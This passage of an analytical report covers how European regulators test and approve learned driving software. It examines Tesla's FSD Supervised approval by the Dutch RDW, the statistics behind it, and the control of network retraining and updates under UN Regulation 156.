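The EU rules lead to distances of the same order. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit when automated vehicles enter the market, although manufacturers may use other measures. By the same calculation, a fleet must run for 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets this limit. That is again 600 million kilometres at an average of 20 km/h, or 1.5 billion at 50 km/h.

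Even these distances understate the driving a test may require, because a good system could easily have a fatal crash along the way. A system whose true rate was exactly five per billion would have only a 5% chance of covering 600 million kilometres without one. A system with half that rate would still have a fatal crash within that distance about four times out of five. A single fatal crash raises the distance needed to show a rate below five per billion to about 950 million kilometres.

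The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Strictly, the count of test kilometres restarts each time the network is retrained, so a company that updates its software every few months would never complete the required distance. In practice, an assessor can give earlier kilometres some weight if the manufacturer shows that the change was small, but that weight rests on a judgement about the change, not on a statistical result.

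The driving must also represent the intended use. Six hundred million kilometres on sunny motorways would provide little evidence of how safely a vehicle drives through a town centre on a wet night. Test drives with a safety driver are also unrepresentative, because the driver prevents some of the crashes that the test is meant to count. A company such as Tesla can collect supervised kilometres very quickly from its customers, but the resulting crash rate is that of the car and driver together.

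The least obvious assumption behind the rule of three is that failures are independent. All the vehicles in a fleet may run identical software, so a new type of road sign could cause the same mistake in hundreds of them within a week. A long record without failures would not have predicted this. The rule is still useful, mainly because it shows that no manufacturer can prove a low death rate by test driving before approval.

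### Near-misses and hard braking

Because deaths are so rare, manufacturers and regulators look for more frequent events that might predict them. GlobalAutoRegs distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near-misses and risky behaviour. Authorities can use these indicators to monitor approved vehicles in service. Before approval, measuring more frequent events shortens testing. If near-misses are 69 times as common as accidents, testers can measure the near-miss rate in a sixty-ninth of the distance needed to measure the accident rate with the same precision.

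The figure of 69 near-accidents per accident is an estimate for human drivers by NEXYAD, a French company whose anticipatory driving software PRISSMA planned to test. Applying it to automated vehicles is risky because people and neural networks fail differently. A person who notices a cyclist late usually brakes hard and often avoids the collision, but a vehicle whose network never detects the cyclist doesn't brake at all.

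Suppose a vehicle gets into 70 critical situations. At the human ratio, 69 end as near-accidents and one as an accident. If the vehicle's network fails to react in one situation out of ten, 63 end as near-accidents and seven as accidents. Judged by near-accidents alone, the vehicle looks slightly safer, even though it has seven times as many accidents.

For this reason, hard braking is an especially poor measure on its own. It can also rise for harmless reasons, such as a network braking for a plastic bag, and a manufacturer can reduce it by making the brakes respond more gently. Time to collision is better, provided testers measure it with separate sensors. If they take it from the vehicle's own list of objects, it will leave out everyone the network missed.

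In the European Commission's October 2026 tests of such measures, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the data came from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded people driving their own cars. The result shows that short distances are typical of crashes, but not that a fleet with fewer short distances will have fewer crashes, let alone that the relationship is the same for learned software.

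To establish that near-misses predict crashes, researchers would have to compare many fleets or software versions and check whether those with more near-misses later had more crashes. The Commission plans to use further datasets and data from the field. Until then, a low near-miss rate supports a claim about careful driving, but not an estimate of the death rate. A high rate is more informative, because a vehicle that keeps getting into near-misses is not driving carefully, whatever the ratio of near-misses to crashes.

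### Scenarios that the developer has not seen

Regnier and colleagues warn that a network will learn any published catalogue of critical scenarios. UTAC, the French vehicle-testing company, drew up PRISSMA's track protocols partly to counter this. It started from the tests of Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that rates car safety, because ordinary driver assistance passes the regulatory tests quite easily.

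UTAC planned to run three basic scenarios ten times each: a child who steps out from behind an obstruction, an adult who crosses from the far side, and a cyclist riding ahead of the car. Regnier and colleagues report that emergency braking systems already on the market do not always give the same result when such tests are repeated. Ten runs are clearly better than one or two, but passing all ten still shows only 74% reliability.

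The testers would then vary the scenarios. The child might carry a stuffed toy, wear a yellow jacket or start walking and break into a run, or a strong light might shine towards the car. None of these variations would matter much to a human driver, so a large change in the result would suggest that the network depends on the appearance of the standard dummy. In other tests, the car scores better if it anticipates hazards, for example by slowing down, as a good driver does, when an obstruction could hide a pedestrian, even if nobody appears.

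Three vehicles were due to take part: a Volkswagen Golf with predictive cruise control, NEXYAD's prototype and a Valeo delivery robot. The Golf's cruise control uses maps and traffic signs. Regnier and colleagues say it uses no machine learning, so it offers a comparison with conventional software. In preliminary runs it slowed for bends on UTAC's motorway track but showed no anticipation on the city track. The testers suspected that the unusual tracks caused this, which would mean that a track test can also underrate a system. They suggested trying it on open roads.

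For the final group, UTAC devised scenarios it called random, which the vehicles should never have encountered before. In one, two pedestrians cross from opposite sides. In another, the car ahead swerves around a cyclist at the last moment. The protocol calls for two runs of each scenario. These are good tests, but they are not really random, because anyone who reads the protocol can train a network for them.

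Regnier and colleagues also mention a stronger version, in which the technical service gives the manufacturer secret, randomised scenarios to run in simulation. The same idea would work on a track. Suppose a vehicle fails in 100 of 1,000 variants of a crossing scenario. It would pass a fixed list of ten that the developer had tuned it for, but testers who drew ten variants at random on the day would have a 65% chance of finding at least one failure, and a 96% chance with 30 draws.

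Manufacturers could fairly object that one of them might get harder scenarios than another. The authority can reduce this problem by drawing the same number of scenarios from each level of difficulty. It also has to record each test's exact settings, because the EU rules require every test to be traceable and repeatable. Once a manufacturer has seen a scenario, the authority should replace it before the next application.

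## Approving an end-to-end system that the rules did not foresee

On 10 April 2026 the RDW, the Dutch approval authority, approved Tesla's FSD ("Full Self-Driving") Supervised, which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. It steers, changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, in cities as well as on motorways. Drivers do not have to hold the wheel, but they must be able to take it at once, and sensors check where they are looking. The approval followed 18 months of testing, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026).

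UN Regulation 171 did not allow for an end-to-end system such as FSD Supervised, or for some of the functions Tesla wanted it to have. The RDW therefore used an exemption procedure in EU law. It pointed out in its approval statement that Ford had already used the procedure for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

### Why the system did not fit Regulation 171

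*ADAS L2 developments*, by two RDW officials (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), gives two reasons why an end-to-end system may not meet all of Regulation 171. Holding the system to specific limits is sometimes impractical, and the system does not suit traditional testing, which relies on getting the same result each time a test is repeated.

For example, Regulation 171 caps how hard an assistance system may corner. In a conventional design, a programmer writes the cap into the planning software, which never selects a sharper path. An end-to-end network has no separate planning step where the cap could go. Engineers can still add a limiter to the network's output, but it would block a sharp swerve to avoid a child as well as a badly judged turn.

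Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence prepared for regulators, argues more broadly that deterministic rules are incompatible with how the network drives. The network learns to imitate good human driving and chooses a path by continuous probabilistic optimisation. Tesla also complains that the regulation makes the system less usable and comfortable, so fewer people would adopt it.

This explains some of the exemptions better than others. Ordinary software can ask the driver to hold the wheel and can cap the speed, so these functions have little to do with how the network steers. In November, Tesla lowered one of its speed settings with a simple update. The exemption procedure covers new "concepts" as well as new technologies, so Tesla could ask for these exemptions too. But they require evidence that drivers stay attentive, which data on how well the network steers cannot provide.

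### How Article 39 works

The procedure is in Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858. The approval authority must grant the approval if the application meets three conditions:

- It states why the new technology or concept is incompatible with the existing rules.
- It describes the effects on safety and the environment, and the measures that ensure at least the level of protection that the waived rules provide.
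- It presents tests and results that prove this.

Under the second condition, if Tesla wants to omit reminders to hold the wheel, the assessor has to determine whether its system without the reminders is as safe as an assistance system that gives them. A comparison with manual driving would not show this, because a system could be safer than an unaided driver and still become more dangerous when the reminders are removed.

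The third condition is awkward for an end-to-end system because the RDW's officials doubt that traditional tests suit such a system. They list "proving statistical relevance" and a driving behaviour exam among the tasks of an assessment. An applicant therefore has to show how often the system behaves well over many drives.

According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, an approval of this kind normally needs authorisation from the European Commission, and member states vote on it in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. Authorisation requires votes in favour from 55% of the states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Tesla therefore needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states.

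Until the vote, the approval is provisional and valid only in the Netherlands, but other countries can recognise it one by one. Eleven had done so by 1 December, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026). A negative vote would invalidate all these national approvals.

A yes vote would affect more than Tesla, because Article 40 would then require the Commission to start adapting the rules themselves, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects that this turns a vote on one product into a major policy decision, which the committee makes behind closed doors with no formal way for outsiders to comment. The objection is reasonable, because a normal change to Regulation 171 passes through UN working groups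 that include consumer and safety bodies, whereas here the exemption comes before the public discussion.

### What the RDW examined

According to Gouweleeuw and Mostert, the authority first compares the new technology with the current regulation and defines the exemptions the technology needs. It assesses the manufacturer's data, studies and test reports, then verifies them by checking the simulation tools and testing on the track and on public roads. It also audits the company's safety management system and reviews the safety concept before and after the tests. Tesla still had to comply with the rest of the regulation, and The Next Web counts more than 400 individual requirements.

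After questions in parliament, the RDW gave some figures in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and testing took more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. The assessment also drew on 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD Supervised. Covering that distance in 3,000 hours would require an average speed of 600 km/h, so most of the kilometres must have come from Tesla's test vehicles.

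The RDW says it checked how Tesla collected the data and whether they were complete, and that its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. This is a proper audit, and it can confirm that 1.8 million kilometres were driven and that the calculations are correct, but the results still cover only the roads, times and drivers that Tesla chose.

If the car passed all of a thousand runs, the usual formula for a series without failures gives an upper limit of about one failure in 330 runs. The RDW has not published how many runs the car passed. It also spread the runs over many kinds of road and weather, so any one situation, such as a cyclist on a roundabout in the rain, may have come up in only a few of them.

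The authority compared the European test data with data from the most recent Tesla models without FSD Supervised. In its public account, it did not specify whether people drove those cars unaided or with another assistance system. This matters because only a comparison with another assistance system directly addresses Article 39's test of equivalence.

### Five exemptions

Tesla asked for five exemptions and submitted eight studies to support its requests. The collision, fatigue and cornering figures below compare FSD Supervised with people driving Teslas manually while active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, were switched on.

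| What Tesla wants the system to do | Main evidence for this request | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. On motorways, begin manoeuvres itself and omit hands-on requests while the car can monitor the driver visually | 99% fewer minor collisions during lane changes; 67% fewer fatigue events | Whether hands-on requests would make it safer still |
| 2. Do the same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions, over 214 million lane changes | The same, and whether the result applies to European streets |
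| 3. Begin manoeuvres even when the driver seems distracted or has just had a warning | Only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds of a warning | How safe that 2.5% was |
| 4. Corner harder than Regulation 171 allows | 55–75% fewer events at or above 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration | Whether the remaining events were necessary |
| 5. Exceed the detected speed limit to suit the traffic | In 98% of high-speed cases, no faster than the median of surrounding traffic | Whether that speed was safe or legal |

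The evidence for the third request is the least convincing. Tesla presents the 2.5% as a sign that drivers pay attention, but 2.5% of 513 million is about 12.8 million lane changes. In about 3.1 million lane changes, or 0.6% of the total, the car had asked the driver within the previous seven seconds to look at the road. The exemption concerns these cases, and the good average over all the other lane changes does not show what happened in them. Tesla should have compared the collision rate after a warning with the rate without one.

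Tesla ran that study in North America with the driver monitoring it uses there. In Europe it observed its own engineering drivers and found that over 90% made at least one safety check (a glance at the mirrors, the side window or the car's screen) before the car crossed the lane line. So up to one in ten made no check, even though they were professionals testing the system.

For the speed exemption, Tesla took 708 random European samples in which the car had exceeded the limit it detected. The car almost never overtook the fastest vehicle nearby. This is decent evidence that it blends in with other traffic, and a car that drives much more slowly than everyone else can also cause trouble. But if everyone does 65 km/h past a school, a car that also does 65 passes this test. The test also depends on the car reading the limit correctly. A Belgian safety group found in September that it often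 does not, according to a headline in Claims Journal, an American insurance publication.

### The American fleet

Tesla's largest studies cover its customers in North America, who drove nearly 2 billion miles with the system in 2025. The studies found that Teslas using the system had a lower collision rate on every type of road than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The rate of major collisions was 69% lower on arterial roads and 40% lower on local roads (incidence rate ratios of 0.31 and 0.60).

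There are too many miles for chance to be a serious explanation, but selection could be one because drivers decide when to switch the system on. Tesla says it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It did separate the results by type of road, but this puts a suburban arterial road on a dry Sunday morning in the same category as that road in freezing rain at rush hour.

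A small example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the system and the human driver are equally safe, with one collision per million kilometres in easy conditions and five in hard ones. Owners use the system mostly when driving is easy, so 95% of its kilometres are easy ones, but only 60% of the manual kilometres are. The collision rates per million kilometres are then

system: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2

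manual: 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5 = 2.6

The ratio is 0.46, so the system appears to prevent 54% of collisions although it prevents none. The figures are invented, but the result lies within the range Tesla reports. More miles would not reduce the bias. Tesla says readers should treat the comparisons as observational associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

In April the RDW warned that European cars use different software versions, and that the American FSD Supervised "is NOT comparable" to the European one. Tesla's biggest numbers therefore come from a different product than the one the RDW was approving. They make it more plausible that the European version works well, but they do not prove that it is as safe as Regulation 171 requires.

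### The European tests

Tesla's engineering drivers covered over 793,000 miles, or about 1.28 million kilometres, in eight European countries. They had no collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance", wording that leaves Tesla to decide whether the system caused a collision. With no such collisions over that distance, we can have 95% confidence that the rate is below about one per 425,000 kilometres. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would take 28 years to drive 425,000 kilometres, so the result does not establish that the system is safer than an ordinary driver.

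Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined the European research for Reuters also considered the sample too small to compare crash rates. Tesla instead used substitute measures such as emergency braking, hard cornering, indicator use and honking. The researchers considered honking and indicator use poor signs of crash danger, and noted that even the link between hard braking and crashes is not well established. They also questioned a comparison between professional drivers and ordinary owners. That objection is serious because a trained driver may take over before hard braking is needed, and the system would get the credit in Tesla's comparison.

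The most informative of Tesla's European studies used fixed routes through six cities. Tesla counted one test each time the car met a listed road element, such as a traffic light, roundabout or crossing. The overall pass rate across over 230,000 tests was above 99%, and there were no safety-critical events. Unlike the fleet studies, this one separated the results by weather and time of day.

High pass rates still leave many failures. The car passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. At that rate, a driver who crosses four roundabouts a day would see a failure roughly every 23 days. The pass rate was 99.2% at intersections (one failure in 125), 99.7% at pedestrian crossings, and 99.9% when giving way to cyclists (one failure in 1,000).

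Since none of the tests involved a safety-critical event, the failures were presumably mild, perhaps hesitation or a missed exit. For a supervised system, a mild failure every few weeks may be acceptable and might even keep the driver alert. If all 230,000 tests were independent, the absence of serious events would put their rate below about one in 77,000 tests. But a car that passes the same crossing 500 times meets different pedestrians on the same road layout, so those tests are not fully independent. The study is good evidence for the routes it covered and weaker evidence for a mountain village in Austria.

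Tesla objects to judging the system by its manoeuvres at all. It argues that driver monitoring, warnings and driver education also contribute to the system's safety, and that a supervised system does not have to drive flawlessly. This is a correct description of driver assistance, but it also means that the first three exemptions need stronger evidence, because they relax the checks on the driver, who is supposed to catch the network's mistakes.

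### The first months on Dutch roads

By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with FSD Supervised without any "relevant incidents", according to the RDW. With zero incidents over that distance, the upper limit on the incident rate is one per 8 million kilometres at 95% confidence.

That limit applies to the driver and the system together. The RDW has not published how often drivers took over, as NodoZone notes. If they took over to prevent something dangerous once every 500 kilometres, they did so 48,000 times in those 24 million kilometres, and they would deserve most of the credit for the clean record. The system would deserve much more of the credit if drivers had to do this only once every 50,000 kilometres.

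The average car had covered only 600 kilometres. New users are probably more watchful than they will be after a year of uneventful driving, so the early record may overstate how safe the driver and system together will be in the long run.

The RDW has not defined "relevant incident" either. According to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*, Tesla reported 12 collisions between April and August in the five countries that then allowed the system, three on motorways and nine elsewhere. Tesla based its findings on more than 100 million kilometres. If the system was active for all of that distance, there was about one collision per 8 million kilometres, and about three would be expected in the first 24 million. Either there were fewer collisions in the early months by chance, or the RDW's term excludes some collisions. In December the RDW again reported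 no relevant incidents that had required it to intervene, which suggests that the term is narrow.

Tesla compared the 12 collisions that happened with the system in use to 627 in manually driven Teslas in the same countries, and calculated that the collision rate was 4.1 times lower with the system. These data are better than the American data because they come from European roads and the European software. But with only 12 collisions, the true ratio could be between about 2.3 and 7.3, and the owners again chose when to use the system.

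For the time being, the RDW requires Tesla to report every month instead of every year. It can investigate further or impose measures based on these reports. This is a sensible response to an approval with so much uncertainty, and the reports would be more useful to everyone else if the RDW published the number of takeovers and collisions per kilometre.

### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

In June, Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* reported that Tesla had claimed, in slides for the Swedish regulator, that its cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. For its own cars, Tesla had counted only crashes that set off an airbag, while the national rate it used for comparison includes much milder ones. It had also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which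 is far older and has fewer safety features.

The slides also claimed that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives. That figure assumes an FSD-equipped Tesla in place of every vehicle in the United States, including freight trucks and motorcycles. Ten of the eleven researchers Reuters asked about the methodology considered the material misleading marketing, according to newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026).

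The RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and carries out its own tests. It denied that Tesla had provided misleading data, supporting similar remarks by the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

The Norwegian road authority, which has seen data from the Dutch assessment, gives the RDW's account some support. It says the data differ from the figures on Tesla's website. But it has also told drivers that Tesla's published statistics make the cars look safer than the data European regulators are reviewing. So the RDW probably did not base its decision on the inflated figures, and the evidence it did use is less impressive than what Tesla tells the public.

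The inflated numbers may still have influenced other countries. A Greek regulator cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" to justify plans to approve the system, and the ministry would not say whether the data were Tesla's. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* reports that Tesla also began lobbying Sweden four days after the Dutch decision, before Swedish regulators had seen any documentation.

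*Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, 2026) reprints a second investigation in October, which examined the European studies and hundreds of pages of correspondence. All seven researchers said that Tesla's study contained no evidence for its central claim, that FSD prevents fatal crashes. In the emails, Tesla also contested the RDW's fee and the depth of its review (summarised in Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*). The RDW answered that it assesses all manufacturers "objectively and independently" and that contact with them is a routine part of its work.

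Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions for either investigation. It responded publicly by putting the evidence dashboard online on 1 September, calling it one of the key pieces of evidence behind the Dutch approval. This was useful because anyone can now read Tesla's own caveats about weather and traffic. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was less cautious, writing on X that the delay in France "will result in deaths", according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). Nothing in the eight studies supports a claim about deaths.

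### Files that stay closed

The RDW's own evidence remains confidential. In April the RDW described FSD Supervised as safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June as "at least as safe". Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* notes this change and reports that the RDW offered no data for either version. Article 39 requires only equivalence, so the June wording would satisfy it. The comparison with other assistance systems is the one that matters legally, but outsiders cannot check it.

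Reuters found that Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024. In April 2025 an employee wanted confirmation that the RDW would "never" release a particular document, and held back further information until this was clear. The RDW says it decides for itself what counts as a trade secret. Regulators in six other countries, including Germany and Denmark, also refused to release data.

Some secrecy is legitimate, because a manufacturer would share less with an authority if competitors could read its design documents. But a competitor would probably learn little from the number of failed runs at roundabouts or the definition of a relevant incident. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds who has helped to draft European rules on automated driving, told Reuters he saw no reason to withhold details of the tests and the car's performance.

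ETSC objects to more than the secrecy. In its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, it argues that independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. It also cites footage of risky behaviour on Dutch roads and two open American investigations, one of them into running red lights. The RDW can reply that the American cars have different software, but that difference also weakens Tesla's North American studies as evidence. In April, ETSC had asked the RDW, in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), about functions that appeared to go further than even the forthcoming, wider version of Regulation 171 would allow.

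Finland's Traficom said the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver, but it was concerned about steep, winding roads and about whether drivers could regain control after a sudden mistake. A car at 50 km/h covers 7 metres in half a second, so even a short delay before the driver's hands return to the wheel can matter. Finland nevertheless recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026).

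### A lower speed margin and a vote in December

The member states' committee first discussed the system on 5 May. The RDW presented its case, but the committee did not vote. EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* reports that Nordic officials asked about speeding, winter safety and the name "Full Self-Driving". Speed became the main obstacle. The approved version let drivers set a margin of up to 50% above the speed limit, and the car could choose its speed within that margin. In a 50 km/h zone, it could therefore drive at 75 km/h, which makes the braking distance 2.25 times as long.

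On 3 November the RDW announced that it had approved Tesla's request for a maximum speed margin of 10%, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). The car can now do 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The margin also returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) explains. The RDW found that the changes had no negative effect on how the system works, so it did not amend the approval. It informed the nine other EU countries then relying on that approval.

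Tesla also tightened the driver monitoring and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving. The RDW says the new name was Tesla's idea, but Germany had made its support conditional on a new name and the 10% limit, so the timing is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Governments that could withhold a vote obtained these concessions, which improved the product. In April, the RDW had found equivalent safety for a system that included the 50% margin, a feature that several other authorities rejected as soon as they looked at it. These judgments are difficult to reconcile, which is the best argument for letting more than one authority examine a new kind of system.

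The vote is due on 15 December 2026, though ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) described that date only as possible. France, which said in July that it would not approve the system as it stood, announced on 4 December that it would vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). It has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. Italy has also declared its support. Most of the countries that have approved the system so far are small, so Tesla needs France and Italy to reach 65% of the population. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the Commission still requires further safety changes before an EU-wide approval.

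### End-to-end systems with nobody supervising

In October 2026, Japan asked the UN group to examine separate provisions for end-to-end systems in automated driving, where no driver has to watch the road.

Regulation 185 should largely remove one of the two difficulties the Dutch officials describe, because it has few fixed limits of the kind that Regulation 171 sets for cornering or hands-on requests. A network can still have a sound safety case even if it cannot be guaranteed to stay within a particular cornering limit.

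The other difficulty, that test results are hard to repeat, gets worse because an automated system has no attentive driver to make up for what the tests missed. For the same reason, the Dutch record of 24 million kilometres would do little to help an applicant. Without a list of detected objects, the assessor also cannot easily tell whether the car stopped for the pedestrian or for the car ahead.

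Separate provisions for end-to-end systems would depart from the technology-neutral approach that Canada and the car industry have long defended, and that Gouweleeuw and Mostert say is also the intention for driver assistance. The case for neutrality is strong for performance requirements, since a mistake endangers a pedestrian just as much when conventional software makes it, but weaker for assessment methods. Regulation 185 could require the same level of safety from every system and still specify, for end-to-end ones, how many varied runs a test needs or what the manufacturer has to disclose about training data.

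The UN group has some reason to settle this early. Under Article 39, the other member states could examine the Dutch decision and have the speed margin lowered before voting on it. Regulation 185 has no such vote, so the first authority to approve an end-to-end driving system would decide for every country that applies the regulation.

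## Controlling retraining, updates and performance in service

Suppose the approved town shuttle has carried passengers for three months when the operator reports that it brakes late for people on crutches. The manufacturer collects several thousand images of people on crutches, adds them to the training data and retrains the network. It could send the new weights to every shuttle overnight, but the authority approved the old ones.

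UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates to cars, buses, trucks, trailers and tractors. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* added it to whole-vehicle approval in stages. Since 7 July 2026, EU authorities have had to refuse registration to any new complete vehicle that does not comply. Vehicles that a second company finishes, such as a van chassis with a body added later, have until July 2029.

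### From new weights to a decision on approval

*UN Regulation No. 156*, whose original text Glama reproduces, requires the manufacturer to first have a software update management system, a set of processes for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An approval authority audits these processes and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It may check them again at any time and withdraw the certificate, but if the certificate merely expires, existing vehicle approvals stay valid.

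For each update, the manufacturer then has to:

1. identify the old and new software exactly, with a version number and a checksum (a short code calculated from the file, which in practice changes if even one weight changes);
2. find out which other systems depend on the updated one, such as the shuttle's planning software, which brakes when the detector reports a person;
3. list the vehicles that will receive the update and confirm that it suits their hardware and existing software;
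4. assess whether the update affects any approved system, for instance because it alters a function or because earlier test results no longer cover the vehicle;
5. verify and validate the update, and record whether it asked an authority for approval;
6. install the update safely and tell the user what has changed.

If the update affects an approved system, the manufacturer notifies the authority. As with brakes, the authority can accept the change based on the documents or ask the technical service for a further test report. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval.

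The manufacturer decides whether an update affects the approval. If it decides that the update does not, the authority may learn of the decision only by inspecting the manufacturer's records. For a retrained network, the most difficult part of the assessment is deciding whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle. Strictly speaking they never do, because every track test was run with the old weights. A manufacturer that wants to keep its old results needs evidence that the new network behaves like the old one in the ways that matter for the approval.

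The regulation also provides for a software identification number, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of another UN Regulation, so a car can have one identifier for its driver assistance under Regulation 171 and another for its steering. For each identifier, the manufacturer's register lists all the software relevant to that approval, with versions and checksums. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the register.

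The number has to change only if a modification leads to an extension or a new approval. Two shuttles can therefore show the same number but run different weights, if the manufacturer judged that the retraining did not affect the approval. Only the register would show the difference. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*, Japan has asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval can see that register. Without access, a country that accepts a foreign approval cannot tell which network the vehicles on its roads are running.

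The 01 series of amendments to Regulation 156 makes software identification numbers more common. Under the interpretation in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a manufacturer that updates registered vehicles assigns a number to every approval it assesses during the update process, except for systems it does not plan to update. A further proposal in May 2026 would add software identification to 13 UN Regulations, including those on braking, lane keeping and driver assistance. According to UNECE documents, it would also let manufacturers obtain separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already registered. Separate approvals would suit learned components, because a network retrained for next year's cameras may perform worse with the cameras in older cars.

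### How small is a small change?

Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer must consider whether an update changes the parameters that define an approved system. For brakes, these include the car's maximum mass. A network's weights are also parameters, but the size of a change in the weights does not reliably predict its effect.

Suppose one unit in a network multiplies 1,000 inputs by their weights, adds up the results and signals a pedestrian if the total exceeds 0.5. The weights are around 0.05 in size, some positive and some negative. For a particular image every input is 1 and the total is 0.45, so the unit gives no signal. If retraining raises each weight by 0.0001, which is only about 0.2% of its size, the total rises by

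1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1

to 0.55, and the unit now signals a pedestrian. A thousand negligible changes have reversed the result.

Conversely, developers can rearrange the units within a layer of the network, together with their connections. Nearly every number then moves to a different place in the file, but the network computes exactly the same function. A limit on how many weights may change, or by how much, would therefore block some harmless updates and allow some dangerous ones.

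A better measure is the change in behaviour, found by running the old and new versions on the same images and counting how often their outputs differ. But the count depends on the images. If people with umbrellas appear in one image out of 10,000, the two versions could agree on 99.99% of images and still disagree on every image that shows someone with an umbrella. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group on automated driving has listed "system updates and thresholds" for its second phase of work, so authorities do not yet have any agreed limit.

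### A better average and a worse scenario

Software engineers use the word regression for a function that worked in the old version and fails in the new one. To look for regressions in the shuttle's detector, the manufacturer runs both versions on stored images of 100,000 people. The figures here are invented:

| People in the test | Number | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
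| On crutches | 2,000 | 40 | 4 |
| Holding umbrellas | 2,000 | 2 | 12 |
| Everyone else | 96,000 | 48 | 45 |
| Total | 100,000 | 90 | 61 |

The retrained detector misses far fewer people on crutches, as the manufacturer intended, and its overall detection rate rises from 99.910% to 99.939%. Both versions meet the limit of one missed person in 1,000. But the new version misses one in 167 people with umbrellas, six times the previous rate, and the shuttle's operating domain includes light rain.

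Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the new version misses the same two people as the old one and ten more, the versions disagree about ten people, and the new version is wrong about all ten. If both were equally good, that would happen about once in 1,000 tests (½¹⁰). In the row for everyone else, a fall from 48 to 45 missed people could mean that the new version finds three more people, or that it finds 23 more and loses 20 whom the old version detected. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of the newly missed people as well as the totals.

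The manufacturer found this regression only because it had labelled umbrellas and had many examples of them. With only 100 umbrella holders in the test, the new version would have had a 55% chance of detecting all of them (0.994¹⁰⁰), in which case the table would have shown no problem. If nobody had labelled umbrellas, the improved total would have hidden the ten new failures.

Regression tests can show which stored cases got worse. They can also put an upper limit on the rate of new failures for a group, if the stored cases include enough different people from it. For example, if 3,000 umbrella holders produce no new failures, the true rate among such people is probably below one in 1,000. But the tests give no assurance about groups missing from the stored cases. They also become less informative with reuse, because developers who keep choosing the version that does best on the same images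 gradually fit the network to them. Some tests of the whole vehicle remain necessary, since a detector that reports people earlier may cause the planning software to brake in situations where it previously did not.

### Learning on the road and retraining in the factory

The manufacturer in this example used data from the road but trained the network on its own computers. Every shuttle then receives the same file, which the company and the authority can test first. With online learning, each shuttle would instead adjust its own network's weights as it drove. Two hundred shuttles would soon have 200 different networks, and a test of one shuttle would not cover the others, or the same shuttle a week later.

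If a vehicle kept learning in service, nobody would check its training data. A shuttle that passes an empty crossing 1,000 times might learn that it need not slow down there. Someone could also feed it false data on purpose. OICA, the car manufacturers' association, called "poisoned data" a major issue in May 2023. False data can also get into training at the factory, but there the developers at least have a chance to find it before the network goes into a vehicle.

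In September 2022 OICA supported GRVA's view that a new version of approval-relevant AI software needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment. According to UNECE, the expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, added that developers would have to freeze such software and test it first. The following May the ITU advised GRVA to consider a general ban on online learning, according to the minutes published with the CLEPA and OICA position paper. The forum's non-binding 2024 guidance also recommends returning to certification for significant updates.

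The binding text is poorly suited to online learning. Regulation 156 defines an update as a "package" that upgrades the software, but a car that adjusts its own weights never receives a package. Such a car would still no longer match the approved type, so its manufacturer could hardly argue that the approval covered it. An explicit ban on online learning would be clearer.

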